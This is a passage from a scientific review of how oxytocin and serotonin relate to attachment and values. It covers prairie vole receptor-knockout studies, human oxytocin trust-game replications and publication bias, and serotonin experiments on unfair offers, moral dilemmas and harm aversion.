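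The Manoli laboratory next tested shorter periods of cohabitation, because a week is a long time for voles to get acquainted. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) first found that ordinary females need about six hours to form a bond and ordinary males about five days. They then tested voles without the oxytocin receptor at those times and again later. A third study from the same laboratory, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), repeated the short cohabitations while recording activity in the nucleus accumbens.

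| Study | Females without the receptor | Males without the receptor | Animals tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berendzen and colleagues | Normal preference after 7 days | Normal preference after 7 days | 106 without the receptor, 106 ordinary |
| Sharma and colleagues | None after 6 hours, normal after 1 day | None after 5 days, normal after 7 days | At least 8 in each group |
| Long and colleagues | Normal preference after 6 hours | After 5 days, 5 preferred the partner and 3 the stranger | 10 females and 9 males without the receptor; 8 and 10 ordinary |

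Voles formed bonds without the oxytocin receptor in all the studies, but the results for females at six hours differ. Sharma and colleagues found that females without the receptor had no preference for their partners and huddled more with strangers than ordinary females did, while Long and colleagues found that such females preferred their partners and avoided strangers. The optical fibres that Long and colleagues implanted in their voles' brains might have changed the animals' behaviour, but the groups were so small that the difference could also be due to chance. The early delay in females' bonding therefore needs replication, preferably by another laboratory.

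The results for males may be easier to reconcile. All ten ordinary males in the 2026 study preferred their partners. The males without the receptor split into two groups, one preferring the partner and the other the stranger, with one animal in between. If males in the earlier study split the same way, strong preferences in opposite directions could have averaged out to "no preference". The receptor might then matter less for whether a male becomes attached than for whether he attaches to the female he lives with.

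Sharma and colleagues also tested how bonded voles treat strangers. They removed a vole's partner for an hour, then put an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex in the cage for twenty minutes. Males and females that lacked the receptor were friendlier to the stranger than ordinary voles were, even though they had behaved normally with their own partners. So preferring a partner and rejecting others seem to be partly separate, and the rejection depends more on oxytocin.

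The journal *eLife* publishes reviews alongside its papers. The editors called the evidence solid but said more animals and more thorough tests of behaviour could strengthen it. One reviewer was surprised that behaviour had changed so little when the activity of so many genes had changed. Another objected that the team had overstated the case that voles can do without the receptor, and thought oxytocin might speed up bonding. The reviewers' questions also led the team to discover a labelling error. The first version had reported that ordinary males preferred ordinary females to females without the receptor, but someone had swapped the labels for the two kinds of female. With the labels corrected, the preference disappeared. The team rechecked its other data and found no further errors.

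Annaliese Beery's group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether the oxytocin receptor matters for friendship too. Prairie voles form lasting, selective relationships with others of the same sex, so researchers can study attachment separately from mating. Using animals from Manoli's laboratory, the group found that voles without the receptor were less selective in these relationships (Black, Komatsu and colleagues, *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, 2025). The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* emphasises outsiders. This fits what Sharma and colleagues saw with mates, and researchers have looked for a similar favouritism in people given oxytocin.

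However the disagreements are settled, the record of who a vole's partner is can't consist of changes in oxytocin receptors, because voles without those receptors could still pick out their partners after a week together. The recordings by Long and colleagues support this. In both sexes, with or without the receptor, sniffing the partner produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens at a reunion days later than at the first meeting, so some lasting change had taken place in these animals' brains. Changed synapses are the most likely explanation, though the recordings pooled the activity of many neurons and can't show where the change was.

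### Why drugs and knockouts disagree

Blocking the oxytocin receptor in an adult vole can prevent it from bonding, but knockout voles, which lack a working copy of the receptor's gene, still bond. Several explanations are possible, and they differ on what oxytocin does.

The oxytocin blockers may prevent bonding by acting on some other receptor. If so, the drug experiments would reveal little about what oxytocin does, and we would have to rely on the knockouts, which suggest that it helps to switch on the rejection of strangers and perhaps speeds up learning.

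But off-target effects are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Using a virus to reduce the number of receptors, with no blocking drug, also disrupts bonding. Results with more selective drugs also suggest that the receptors matter. Johnson and colleagues gave male voles LIT-001, a compound that activates oxytocin receptors, enters the brain easily and has little effect on vasopressin receptors. It helped the males form a preference when they received it before spending four hours with a female.

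Males given LIT-001 after the four hours, just before the test, showed no clear preference. This counts against the idea that oxytocin simply makes a vole love its partner more, since the drug should then have strengthened the preference. Johnson and colleagues suggest that active oxytocin receptors normally signal that a companion is present, so a male with the drug in his brain may have had less reason to seek out his partner. Oxytocin would then do two of the four jobs at different times, helping the male learn the attachment during cohabitation and scaling how strongly it motivates him afterwards. The evidence for the second job is thin, because it comes from nine males given the drug and eight given a dummy injection, and rests on a statistically significant preference in the second group but not the first. Retesting the males after the drug wore off would show whether their attachment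 had survived.

Another possibility is that vasopressin receptors compensate for the missing oxytocin receptors. Oxytocin can also activate V1a, a vasopressin receptor, and some of its effects on general sociability depend on V1a. If this is how the knockout animals bond, they could still depend on a neuromodulator to learn the attachment, and their bonding would not be evidence that wiring alone is enough.

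The knockouts show no sign of a stronger vasopressin system. Berendzen and colleagues found normal V1a binding in the few animals they checked and no increase in either peptide. Sharma and colleagues later found fewer neurons producing oxytocin and vasopressin in part of the hypothalamus, and slightly lower V1a gene activity in the nucleus accumbens. These results don't rule out a substitution, because a normal number of V1a receptors might be enough. Blocking V1a receptors in the knockouts would test this directly.

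Even so, cross-talk alone can't explain the clash. An ordinary vole given an oxytocin blocker still has its V1a receptors, so if those could simply take over, it should still form a pair bond. But older experiments found that voles needed both types of receptor to bond. Cross-talk can explain the clash only if growing up without the oxytocin receptor somehow makes the vasopressin route more effective.

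Developmental compensation is the idea that a brain that never had the receptor develops differently, in ways that make up for its absence. Losing the receptor later could therefore be more disruptive than never having had it. Berendzen and Manoli give an example from zebrafish. Reducing the activity of one gene causes severe defects in the blood vessels, but fish born without the gene look normal because other genes become more active and compensate.

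The knockout voles do develop differently. Sharma and colleagues found 1,014 genes whose activity in the nucleus accumbens differed between knockouts and ordinary voles. Female knockouts had fewer oxytocin-producing neurons from birth, while males had fewer only as adults. But nobody has identified a change that makes up for the missing receptor, and some of these differences may be damage rather than compensation.

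If the knockouts compensate for the missing receptor, oxytocin could still be what normally drives voles to learn attachment, because a knockout experiment doesn't show what a component does in a brain that has it. Compensation also makes it harder to say where the innate drive to bond is stored. The drive survived the loss of the entire oxytocin receptor map, so that map can't be the only possible store. Its replacement could be another receptor map, such as the one for vasopressin, or a difference in wiring.

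Differences in test length may also explain part of the disagreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary vole closes half of the remaining gap to a full preference each day, and a knockout closes a quarter. After one day, the ordinary vole has 50% of a full preference and the knockout has 25%. After seven days, they have 99% and 87%, a difference that a study with small groups could easily miss. A receptor that only affected the speed of learning would therefore seem essential in short experiments and unnecessary in long ones. In Doya's scheme, this would be a change in the learning rate, which he assigned to acetylcholine.

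Several findings support this view. Blocking the receptor for only the first few hours of cohabitation delays a preference, and adding receptors makes one form sooner. Long and colleagues favour a version of it in which oxytocin speeds up bonding but isn't strictly necessary. However, a blocker given in the nucleus accumbens before and during a prolonged cohabitation still interfered with males' preference. Slower learning also doesn't explain why bonded knockouts are friendlier to strangers.

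A combination of slower learning and developmental compensation probably fits the evidence best. Under either explanation, oxytocin helps an animal learn a bond but does not have to store it. The evidence for compensation is mostly indirect, though, because the drugs and the knockouts differ in both timing and location. The drugs act in adulthood and often in one region, whereas the mutation acts from conception and throughout the body.

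A newer tool could separate these differences. In *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain*, Loth, Mesch and colleagues (2025) injected viruses that turn a chosen gene up or down without cutting the DNA. In the nucleus accumbens of adult voles, they reduced the activity of the oxytocin receptor gene by 87% in one set of animals and raised it more than fourfold in another. They measured only gene activity, not bonding. If adults with the gene turned down still bonded normally after a week, there would be less need to explain normal bonding by compensation during development. If these adults failed to bond even after several weeks, that explanation would be much harder to avoid.

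## Oxytocin and human trust, empathy and favouritism

Researchers have bred voles without oxytocin receptors but can't do the same with people, so most human experiments add oxytocin instead. A volunteer sprays oxytocin or a placebo into each nostril, waits about 45 minutes, and then plays a game for money or judges photographs of faces. These experiments gave oxytocin its reputation for making people trusting and kind, but the most famous result has replicated poorly. Studies of patients whose bodies release little oxytocin may tell us more, but they are still at an early stage.

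### The trust game

Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, measured trust by how much money an investor sends a trustee in a game between anonymous players. Each player starts with 12 units. The investor can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, and the experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. The trustee then decides how much to send back, if anything. If the investor sends all 12 units, the trustee holds 48. An even split would leave both players with 24, twice what they started with, but a selfish trustee can keep everything and leave the investor with nothing. No pair plays together twice, so the investor can't retaliate.

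The players were male students in Zurich. The 29 investors who took oxytocin sent an average of 9.6 units, against 8.1 for the 29 on placebo, which the team reported as a 17% difference. Thirteen of the oxytocin group sent the maximum, compared with six of the placebo group. Oxytocin might simply have made the men more willing to risk money, so the team had 61 other men play a version in which a random mechanism with the same odds replaced the trustee. In that version, the oxytocin and placebo groups both sent an average of 7.5 units.

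The trustees who took oxytocin sent back no more than those on the placebo. The trustee's choice is the better test of concern for someone else, because trustees give up the money they return and get nothing for it. The investors who took oxytocin didn't expect more money back either, and Kosfeld and colleagues suggested that the drug had made them less averse to betrayal. So even if we accept the experiment's results, the men who took oxytocin were more willing to risk being cheated, but there was little sign that they cared more about strangers.

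The result was also statistically borderline. The team used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.029. A two-sided test would roughly double that, to just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

### Later trust games

Ten years later, Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, found six more experiments that combined the spray with the trust game. Baumgartner's team ran the game in a brain scanner, and at first the oxytocin and placebo groups' transfers differed by only about a tenth of a unit. The researchers then told investors that half their partners had betrayed them. Investors on the placebo cut their transfers, while those on oxytocin didn't. Another team ran a similar experiment without the scanner and didn't find this difference. In an experiment by Mikolajczak and colleagues, oxytocin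 had its largest effect when the partner was a computer that responded at random, which is hard to reconcile with an effect on social trust. Yao and colleagues found that women on oxytocin became less trusting.

Nave and colleagues pooled all seven experiments, with 481 people. They expressed the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In the original experiment, *d* was about 0.51, which means that a randomly chosen man on oxytocin would send more than a randomly chosen man on the placebo about 64% of the time, assuming the transfers follow a bell curve. The pooled *d* was 0.077, which corresponds to about 52%, and the data were compatible with no effect.

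A defender of the original result could reply that the later teams had changed the procedure. In Zurich, the men spent five minutes sitting at tables where they could talk, and some researchers thought oxytocin might need a little human contact to work. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues describe the large replication they published in 2020 to test this. The team included Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the original paper. They registered their prediction in advance and recruited 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. Some sat in private cubicles and never met. Others first sat together in groups of eight and knew that their partner would be from that group.

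Oxytocin did not increase trust among the men who had met. Judging by questionnaires, meeting may even have made them feel less connected. The contact also differed from that in the original Zurich study, where players knew they would not play with anyone from their own table. But if an effect disappears after such a small change, we can't learn much from it about human trust in general.

The replication also produced an unexpected pattern. Among the men who never met, those who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier seemed to become more trusting on oxytocin. Searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up some pattern, and the team urged caution. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026) describes their follow-up experiment on 359 men, all with low scores, who played under strict anonymity. Those on oxytocin sent about 15% more. Adding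 the earlier low-trust men brings the total to 578 and the effect to almost 17%, but 15% is the fairer estimate because the earlier men's results had suggested the hypothesis. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, report that the effect held with and without controls for personality. The effect was no larger in men with the very lowest scores.

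Another large replication conflicts with this finding. Kroll and colleagues tested 211 people, combined their data with data from 321 people in the 2020 replication, and concluded that any effect was too small for most laboratory studies to pursue. They also found no evidence that the effect depended on a person's baseline trust. But because they did not recruit only low-trust people, they probably had fewer of them and less chance of detecting an effect in that group. Vogt and colleagues tested that group more directly, but their team includes the researchers who first noticed the pattern, so an independent team should repeat the test. On current evidence, oxytocin spray probably doesn't make people in general more trusting, but it may make wary men somewhat less wary of anonymous strangers.

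### Whether the spray reaches the brain

Researchers hope that oxytocin sprayed into the nose bypasses the blood-brain barrier by travelling along nerves and blood vessels, but *Dose-response effects of exogenous oxytocin on social cognition* (Barton, Pruin and colleagues, 2025) describes the direct evidence for this in humans as limited.

For years, most papers justified giving oxytocin as a nasal spray by citing a single experiment from 2002, which had measured vasopressin rather than oxytocin. Nave and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had detected a rise in oxytocin in human cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, after a spray. Three people received oxytocin and one received a placebo. The oxytocin level had not risen after 45 minutes, when experimenters typically start their tests, but it had after 75. Of three small studies of macaques, two found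 a rise after a nasal dose, and the third found one only when the monkeys inhaled a mist from a nebuliser.

Oxytocin might reach brain tissue before it shows up in the fluid. After a spray, brain scans also show increased blood flow in several regions that have oxytocin receptors. But oxytocin also acts on organs outside the brain, and those effects could change brain activity indirectly.

This problem weakens the negative results as well as the positive ones. If hardly any oxytocin entered the men's brains, we can't learn much about what it does there from their unchanged behaviour. The failed replications are good evidence that the spray doesn't work as claimed, but much weaker evidence that people's own oxytocin plays no part in trust.

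### Small samples and unpublished failures

*Is there a Publication Bias in Behavioural Intranasal Oxytocin Research on Humans?* (Lane, Luminet and colleagues, 2016) reports everything a laboratory at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium had found about oxytocin. The laboratory's eight studies included 453 people and 25 tasks, and oxytocin had a statistically significant overall effect on only one task. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 25. Yet the laboratory had published five papers from these studies, only one of which reported a null result, and journals had repeatedly rejected its other null findings.

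The one successful task measured trust by whether participants sealed and taped the envelope in which they handed in answers about their sexual habits and fantasies. Only 7% of the oxytocin group did both, compared with 80% of the placebo group. But the experimenter knew who had taken oxytocin and could have influenced participants without meaning to. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* reports that the effect vanished when the same laboratory repeated the task twice with experimenters who didn't know.

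Small samples make this problem worse. Lane and colleagues cite an estimate that the average oxytocin study in healthy people had a 16% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers test 1,000 ideas and 70 are correct. With a 16% chance of detecting each correct idea, they would find about 11. They would also get about 46 false positives from the 930 wrong ideas, so roughly four out of five positive results would be false. The estimate that Lane and colleagues cite also puts the share of false discoveries above 80%.

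Small samples can also hide real effects. *Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests* re-examined 34 non-significant results from one laboratory's unpublished data. In 25 of them, the data were too imprecise to show whether oxytocin had an effect.

### Reading faces and feeling sympathy

Studies of empathy often measure how well people recognise others' emotions, which they can do without caring about those others. In the best-known experiment, 30 people looked at 36 photographs and chose the word that best described each person's emotional state. They got about 27 right after oxytocin and about 26 after a placebo, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a critical review from 2022. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* cites a later meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of studies, that found no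 effect on this test.

Barton and colleagues are more positive about emotion recognition as a whole. At the standard dose, eighteen studies found some kind of improvement, six found none and one found that people got worse. But the improvements were inconsistent, with some studies finding that oxytocin helped people recognise fear or disgust and others that it helped with positive emotions. Researchers who test several emotions and report whichever one improves would produce a similar pattern even if oxytocin did nothing.

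Sympathy is closer to a value. The Louvain laboratory measured it in 60 men who read about someone in trouble. The men on oxytocin reported slightly less compassion and sympathy than those on placebo, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Favouring one's own group

In 2010 De Dreu and colleagues proposed that oxytocin makes people favour their own group. They used games in which players can help their teammates and can also harm a rival team. In three experiments, summarised in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology*, people who took oxytocin trusted and helped their own group more than people who took a placebo, but were no more hostile towards the other group and distrusted it no more.

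People can still treat outsiders worse without disliking them more. In *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members*, De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012) varied how much a rival group could hurt the player and how much it could hurt the player's teammates. They concluded that oxytocin led men to withhold cooperation from the rivals to protect vulnerable teammates.

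Later reviews have mostly supported the idea that oxytocin promotes favouritism towards one's own group. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (2022) describes an experiment in which Dutch people who took oxytocin liked other Dutch people more, while their feelings about other nationalities, such as Germans, did not change. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin raised trust in members of one's own group but not in outsiders. By contrast, *Oxytocin, but not Vasopressin, Increases both Parochial and Universal Altruism* reports that oxytocin also increased altruism towards outsiders.

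The favouritism studies share the weaknesses of the other oxytocin spray research, and a meta-analysis can't make up for unpublished failed experiments. The idea that oxytocin increases favouritism needs a large preregistered test like the one the trust result received. Evidence from voles makes it a little more plausible, since voles without the oxytocin receptor are friendlier to strangers and less selective in their friendships.

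If the finding holds, oxytocin strengthens an existing bias rather than making people kinder in general. It would then be a poor candidate for the source of the value, because the Dutch volunteers had learned who counts as a compatriot long before they took the spray. Oxytocin could only change how much weight they gave to that distinction.

### Weeks of treatment

Single-dose trials can't show whether people learn anything from oxytocin over time. Trials in autistic people come closer to testing this, because participants usually take oxytocin daily for weeks. *The Effect of Intranasal Oxytocin on Social Interaction in Adults and Children* (Fang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 trials with 733 people, lasting four days to 12 weeks. On a scale similar to Cohen's *d*, oxytocin and placebo differed by 0.05, and the data ruled out more than a small benefit.

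*Optimal dose of oxytocin to improve social impairments and repetitive behaviors* (2025) also found no significant benefit overall, but found a large one at 48 units a day, twice the usual single dose. That result looks doubtful because Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between higher and lower doses. In the largest of their trials at 48 units, with 103 men, the placebo group also improved slightly more than the oxytocin group, although that trial used a different scale.

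These trials provide only indirect evidence about values, because their scales measure social communication and interaction. An autistic person who finds conversation hard may care about other people as much as anyone.

### People who release little oxytocin

Tumours, inflammation and head injuries can damage the cells that make vasopressin. The resulting condition, called vasopressin deficiency or central diabetes insipidus, makes people very thirsty and causes them to produce large amounts of urine. A synthetic version of vasopressin controls both symptoms, but many patients still have psychological problems, according to *Oxytocin substitution therapy in patients with AVP deficiency (central diabetes insipidus)*, a 2026 trial protocol. The same parts of the hypothalamus make oxytocin, so these patients may lack oxytocin too.

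Ordinary blood tests can't settle whether patients with hypothalamic or pituitary disorders lack oxytocin. *Arginine Vasopressin Deficiency and Oxytocin Deficiency in the Endocrine Clinic* notes that studies have found lower, similar and higher resting levels in these patients than in healthy people. In 2023 Atila and colleagues at the University Hospital Basel tried to provoke oxytocin release with MDMA (ecstasy). *Oxytocin*, a review of the hormone's role in pituitary disease, reports that blood levels rose by 500 to 800% in healthy people but did not rise in the patients. The healthy volunteers also became more sociable, less anxious and happier, as is typical with the drug, while these effects were weak or missing in the patients.

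Other studies have looked at empathy without using MDMA. The same review describes people with craniopharyngioma, a tumour near the pituitary gland, whose oxytocin didn't rise in tests that raised it by 50 to 200% in healthy people. They scored lower on empathy and recognising emotions, and higher on depression and anxiety. *Hypopituitarism is associated with lower oxytocin concentrations and reduced empathic ability* reports a similar link in patients with underactive pituitary glands.

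This natural experiment is better than the spray studies because it concerns the body's own supply of oxytocin, which may have been low for years. It still has several weaknesses. The patients also lack vasopressin, and their medicine may not replace its effects in the brain. Tumours and surgery can damage nearby tissue. MDMA also releases a lot of serotonin, so oxytocin may not be the only cause of the good feelings. The researchers measured oxytocin in the blood, which is an unreliable guide to the brain. However, a shortage of other pituitary hormones can't fully account for the psychological problems, because patients with vasopressin deficiency alone have them too.

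Even a perfect version of the MDMA test would only measure feelings over a single afternoon. A patient who feels no rush of closeness on the drug might still drive all night to help his brother. To learn about his values, researchers would have to ask him and his family what he protected and pursued before he fell ill, and whether that has changed. Someone who fell ill as an adult would be especially informative, because he formed his main attachments while his oxytocin system still worked. If he still cared about the same people, oxytocin probably isn't needed to store an attachment, though it might have helped form it.

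The 2026 protocol describes a randomised trial in which these patients will receive oxytocin or a placebo. If their empathy improves during treatment and fades afterwards, oxytocin is probably strengthening a concern they already have. An improvement that outlasts the treatment would suggest that oxytocin helped them learn something.

### What the human evidence can reach

Most of the human data concern scaling, and they support only modest claims even about that. The strongest spray result, in low-trust men, appeared soon after a single dose, as a change in scale should. But a man who sends a stranger more money may care about the stranger as much as before and worry less about losing out. Kosfeld's finding that oxytocin did not make trustees return more money points that way. If so, oxytocin changed how the men expressed their values, by removing an obstacle, without changing the values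 themselves.

None of these experiments tested whether oxytocin stores a value, since none checked whether an existing attachment disappears when oxytocin does. There is also little evidence in people that oxytocin teaches values. The autism trials gave oxytocin for long enough to teach something, but they measured social skills rather than new attachments. The evidence that oxytocin helps an animal learn whom to care about comes mainly from voles.

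## Serotonin, harm and fairness

Serotonin is easier to manipulate in people than oxytocin. Serotonin can't cross the blood-brain barrier, but the amino acid neurons use to make it can, and so can several common antidepressants. The psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues have used both to test whether serotonin affects how people respond to unfair treatment and how willing they are to cause harm. Single doses changed people's choices, and in one experiment the change was large. Studies lasting weeks have mostly found smaller effects.

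### Lowering and raising serotonin

Researchers lower serotonin by depriving the brain of tryptophan, the amino acid from which serotonin is made. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* (Kanen, Arntz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, acute tryptophan depletion. Volunteers fast for at least nine hours, then drink a mixture of all the essential amino acids except tryptophan. Tryptophan in their blood reaches its lowest point about six hours later, and their brains make and release less serotonin. The placebo drink also contains tryptophan.

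Researchers usually raise serotonin with a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, or SSRI. Neurons take serotonin back up after releasing it, and SSRIs block this, so each release acts for longer. Most of the experiments used the antidepressant citalopram or its active component, escitalopram.

Neither method is guaranteed to change serotonin as intended. Kanen and colleagues warn that a single dose of an SSRI can lower serotonin in the regions where serotonin axons end. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which serotonin levels fell during the first week of treatment and rose over the next two. They add that nobody can reliably measure the serotonin between cells in a living human brain without surgery, so experimenters have to infer how a drug changed it. Still,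 depletion and citalopram have tended to push people's choices in opposite directions, which would be surprising if both lowered serotonin in the regions that affect those choices.

### Rejecting unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, but Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, note that people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

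In 2008 Crockett and colleagues had 20 healthy volunteers play as responders in two sessions a week apart, once after tryptophan depletion and once after a placebo. The proposer was a computer, according to NEJM Clinician, but the volunteers didn't know this. After depletion they rejected about 81% of very unfair offers (around a fifth of the money), compared with about 65% after the placebo. Depletion didn't change their mood, their ability to hold back a response, or how unfair they judged the offers to be.

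A second experiment, published in 2010, raised serotonin instead. According to NEJM Clinician, it was placebo-controlled, and 24 volunteers took citalopram and, on another occasion, atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline. Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, give the rejection rates for unfair offers as about 34% on citalopram, 48% on the placebo and 50% on atomoxetine. This looks roughly like the reverse of the depletion result, except that citalopram affected only moderately unfair offers, of 27 to 33% of the money, and made no difference to the very unfair ones.

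People might reject more offers after depletion because they care more about fairness or because they have become more vengeful. Crockett raised both possibilities on the podcast Bioethics Bites, and a later brain-imaging experiment gives some support to the second. After depletion, the ventral striatum, which responds to rewards, reacted less to fair offers, whereas we would expect fair offers to become more rewarding if people cared more about fairness. The dorsal striatum reacted more when people rejected unfair offers, and rejection increased most in the people whose dorsal striatum response increased most. However, activity in the striatum is an indirect measure of what someone finds rewarding.

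Siegel and Crockett proposed that serotonin shifts the weight people put on what happens to others. A simplified version of their idea is:

value of a split = own share + *w* × other person's share

The weight *w* is positive for someone who wants the other person to do well, zero for someone purely selfish, and negative for someone spiteful. It also depends on the situation, because many people are generous when they are ahead and spiteful when they are behind. Suppose a proposer has £30 and offers £5. Accepting is worth 5 + 25*w* to the responder and rejecting is worth nothing, so the responder rejects the offer if *w* is below −0.2. Someone with a *w* of −0.25 would reject the £5, and a drug that raised *w* to −0.15 would make the same person accept it. A modest change in weight can therefore reverse a decision if the person was already close to the threshold.

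### Harming one to save several

The 2010 experiment also included moral dilemmas. In some well-known ones, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, the volunteer judges whether it is acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards one worker. In another, the volunteer judges whether it is acceptable to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. People approve of flipping the switch far more often than pushing the man, although one person dies and five survive in both cases.

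Citalopram made the volunteers less likely to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in the footbridge case. Atomoxetine had no such effect. Nearly all the change came from volunteers who had scored high on an empathy questionnaire.

Crockett's team explained both results as an increased aversion to harming others. Rejecting an unfair offer costs the proposer money, so someone more reluctant to cause harm should reject fewer offers and also refuse to push the man.

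The dilemma result could also reflect a general tendency to say no. Researchers usually ask whether an action is permissible, so a volunteer who has become more likely to avoid anything unpleasant will answer "no" more often. Siegel and Crockett cite a study by Pastötter and colleagues in which negative emotions made people more likely to answer "not permissible", whether the question was about harming one person or about failing to harm them. But this tendency can't explain the ultimatum game result, because citalopram made people say yes to more offers.

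The effect on dilemmas isn't specific to serotonin either. In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2013), healthy volunteers given propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors, also became less willing to sacrifice one person for several. The drug slowed their hearts without affecting their reported mood. This counts against the idea that people refuse to push the man because the thought of it agitates them, since a drug that calms the body should then have made them more willing.

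The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan suggested, based on the citalopram result, that serotonin might make people morally worse. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, the passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253, would have acted if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence concerned hypothetical harm to innocent people, in dilemmas that often have no agreed answer. Schuringa faced no such dilemma, and the passengers who stayed in their seats were frightened rather than morally opposed to stopping an attacker. Crockett told Bioethics Bites that the effects were "fairly subtle" and wouldn't dramatically change anyone's character.

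### Money for electric shocks

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment in which volunteers faced real consequences. The researchers gave 89 healthy people either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo, and gave a separate group levodopa, which raises dopamine. They adjusted an electric shock to the wrist until each person found it mildly painful. Each person then made 172 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more. The chooser always got the money, but the shocks went sometimes to the chooser and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices and the researchers carried it out.

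The team summarised each person's choices with a number called kappa (κ), which measures aversion to harm. Leaving aside a term that allows losses to count for more than gains, the model is:

value of switching = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

At a κ of 0, a person would accept any number of shocks for more money. As κ approaches 1, the person would pay almost anything to avoid a single shock. The break-even price of a shock is κ divided by (1 − κ), which is a third of a unit of money at a κ of 0.25 and a whole unit at 0.5. The researchers estimated one κ for shocks to the person choosing and another for shocks to the stranger. The full model correctly predicted 84% of the choices.

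| Who receives the shock | Cost per shock, placebo | Cost per shock, citalopram | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person choosing | 35p | 60p | 1.7 times |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p | 1.7 times |

People on placebo wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Citalopram raised both amounts by about the same proportion. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger than people on placebo did.

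This resembles a modulator that multiplies two drives equally, since a stranger's pain mattered about as much as usual relative to the person's own. But citalopram did change one priority by making both kinds of pain matter more relative to money. A stranger would certainly have been better off paired with someone on the drug, apparently because it made anyone's pain matter more to that person.

Crockett and colleagues designed the experiment to rule out impulsivity as an explanation. In some trials people had to press a key to increase the shocks, and in others to reduce them. If citalopram had only made people slower to act, it should have reduced shocks only in the first kind of trial. The team found that a change in impulsivity couldn't explain the results. The drug also left pain thresholds unchanged, so the shocks hurt as much as before. Lighter people, who received more of the drug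 per kilogram, showed a larger effect, though people of different weights may differ in other ways.

Mood is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who feels slightly unwell might be less willing to trade pain for money, even if serotonin has no special role in valuing harm. People on citalopram reported feeling somewhat more "feeble", "troubled" and "incompetent", though none of these differences was significant once the team corrected for the number of feelings measured. The drug's effect on harm aversion remained significant when the team controlled for these feelings, but only just (p = 0.047 for shocks to oneself and 0.049 for shocks to the stranger).

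### Caution, impulse and emotion

The 2015 results make it unlikely that serotonin specifically controls concern for other people. It might instead make people more averse to bad outcomes in general. Rats with depleted serotonin become insensitive to punishment, and people with modestly depleted serotonin no longer slow down as usual when something bad is likely. But if serotonin increased a general aversion to bad outcomes, we might expect citalopram to have made people in the shock experiment weigh losses more heavily relative to gains, and it didn't. The effect therefore doesn't seem to extend to everything unpleasant.

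The shock experiment counts against impulsivity as an explanation, but the fairness results could still partly depend on it. Kanen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who preferred small immediate rewards also rejected more unfair offers, and depletion increased both tendencies. In *Serotonin and Social Norms*, 32 people played a game in which several players harvest a shared resource that can run out. Eight of the 16 depleted players exhausted it, compared with two of the 16 controls, and the depleted players ended with fewer points. Players' scores on an impulsivity questionnaire showed no consistent relationship with how they did, although the depleted players' behavior looks like a failure of self-control.

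Serotonin might also act through social emotions. Kanen and colleagues showed 73 people cartoons of someone being unjustly harmed and asked how they would feel as the victim and as the person responsible. Those who had undergone depletion reported stronger negative emotions overall. After depletion, more empathic people reported more guilt, while people with more psychopathic traits reported more annoyance. The same chemical change may therefore produce different emotions depending on a person's existing traits.

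That pattern would fit the idea that serotonin scales dispositions stored elsewhere, but the evidence for it is thin. The correlation between empathy and guilt was 0.39 after depletion and 0.27 after the placebo, a small difference in groups of fewer than 40, and the team didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. It is also puzzling that depletion should increase guilt in empathic people but make people in other experiments more retaliatory, since guilt usually restrains people from harming others. Kanen and colleagues cite studies in which LSD, psilocybin and MDMA, which all act on the serotonin system, increased empathy. Those drugs do much more than an ordinary rise in serotonin does, so the studies don't resolve the puzzle.

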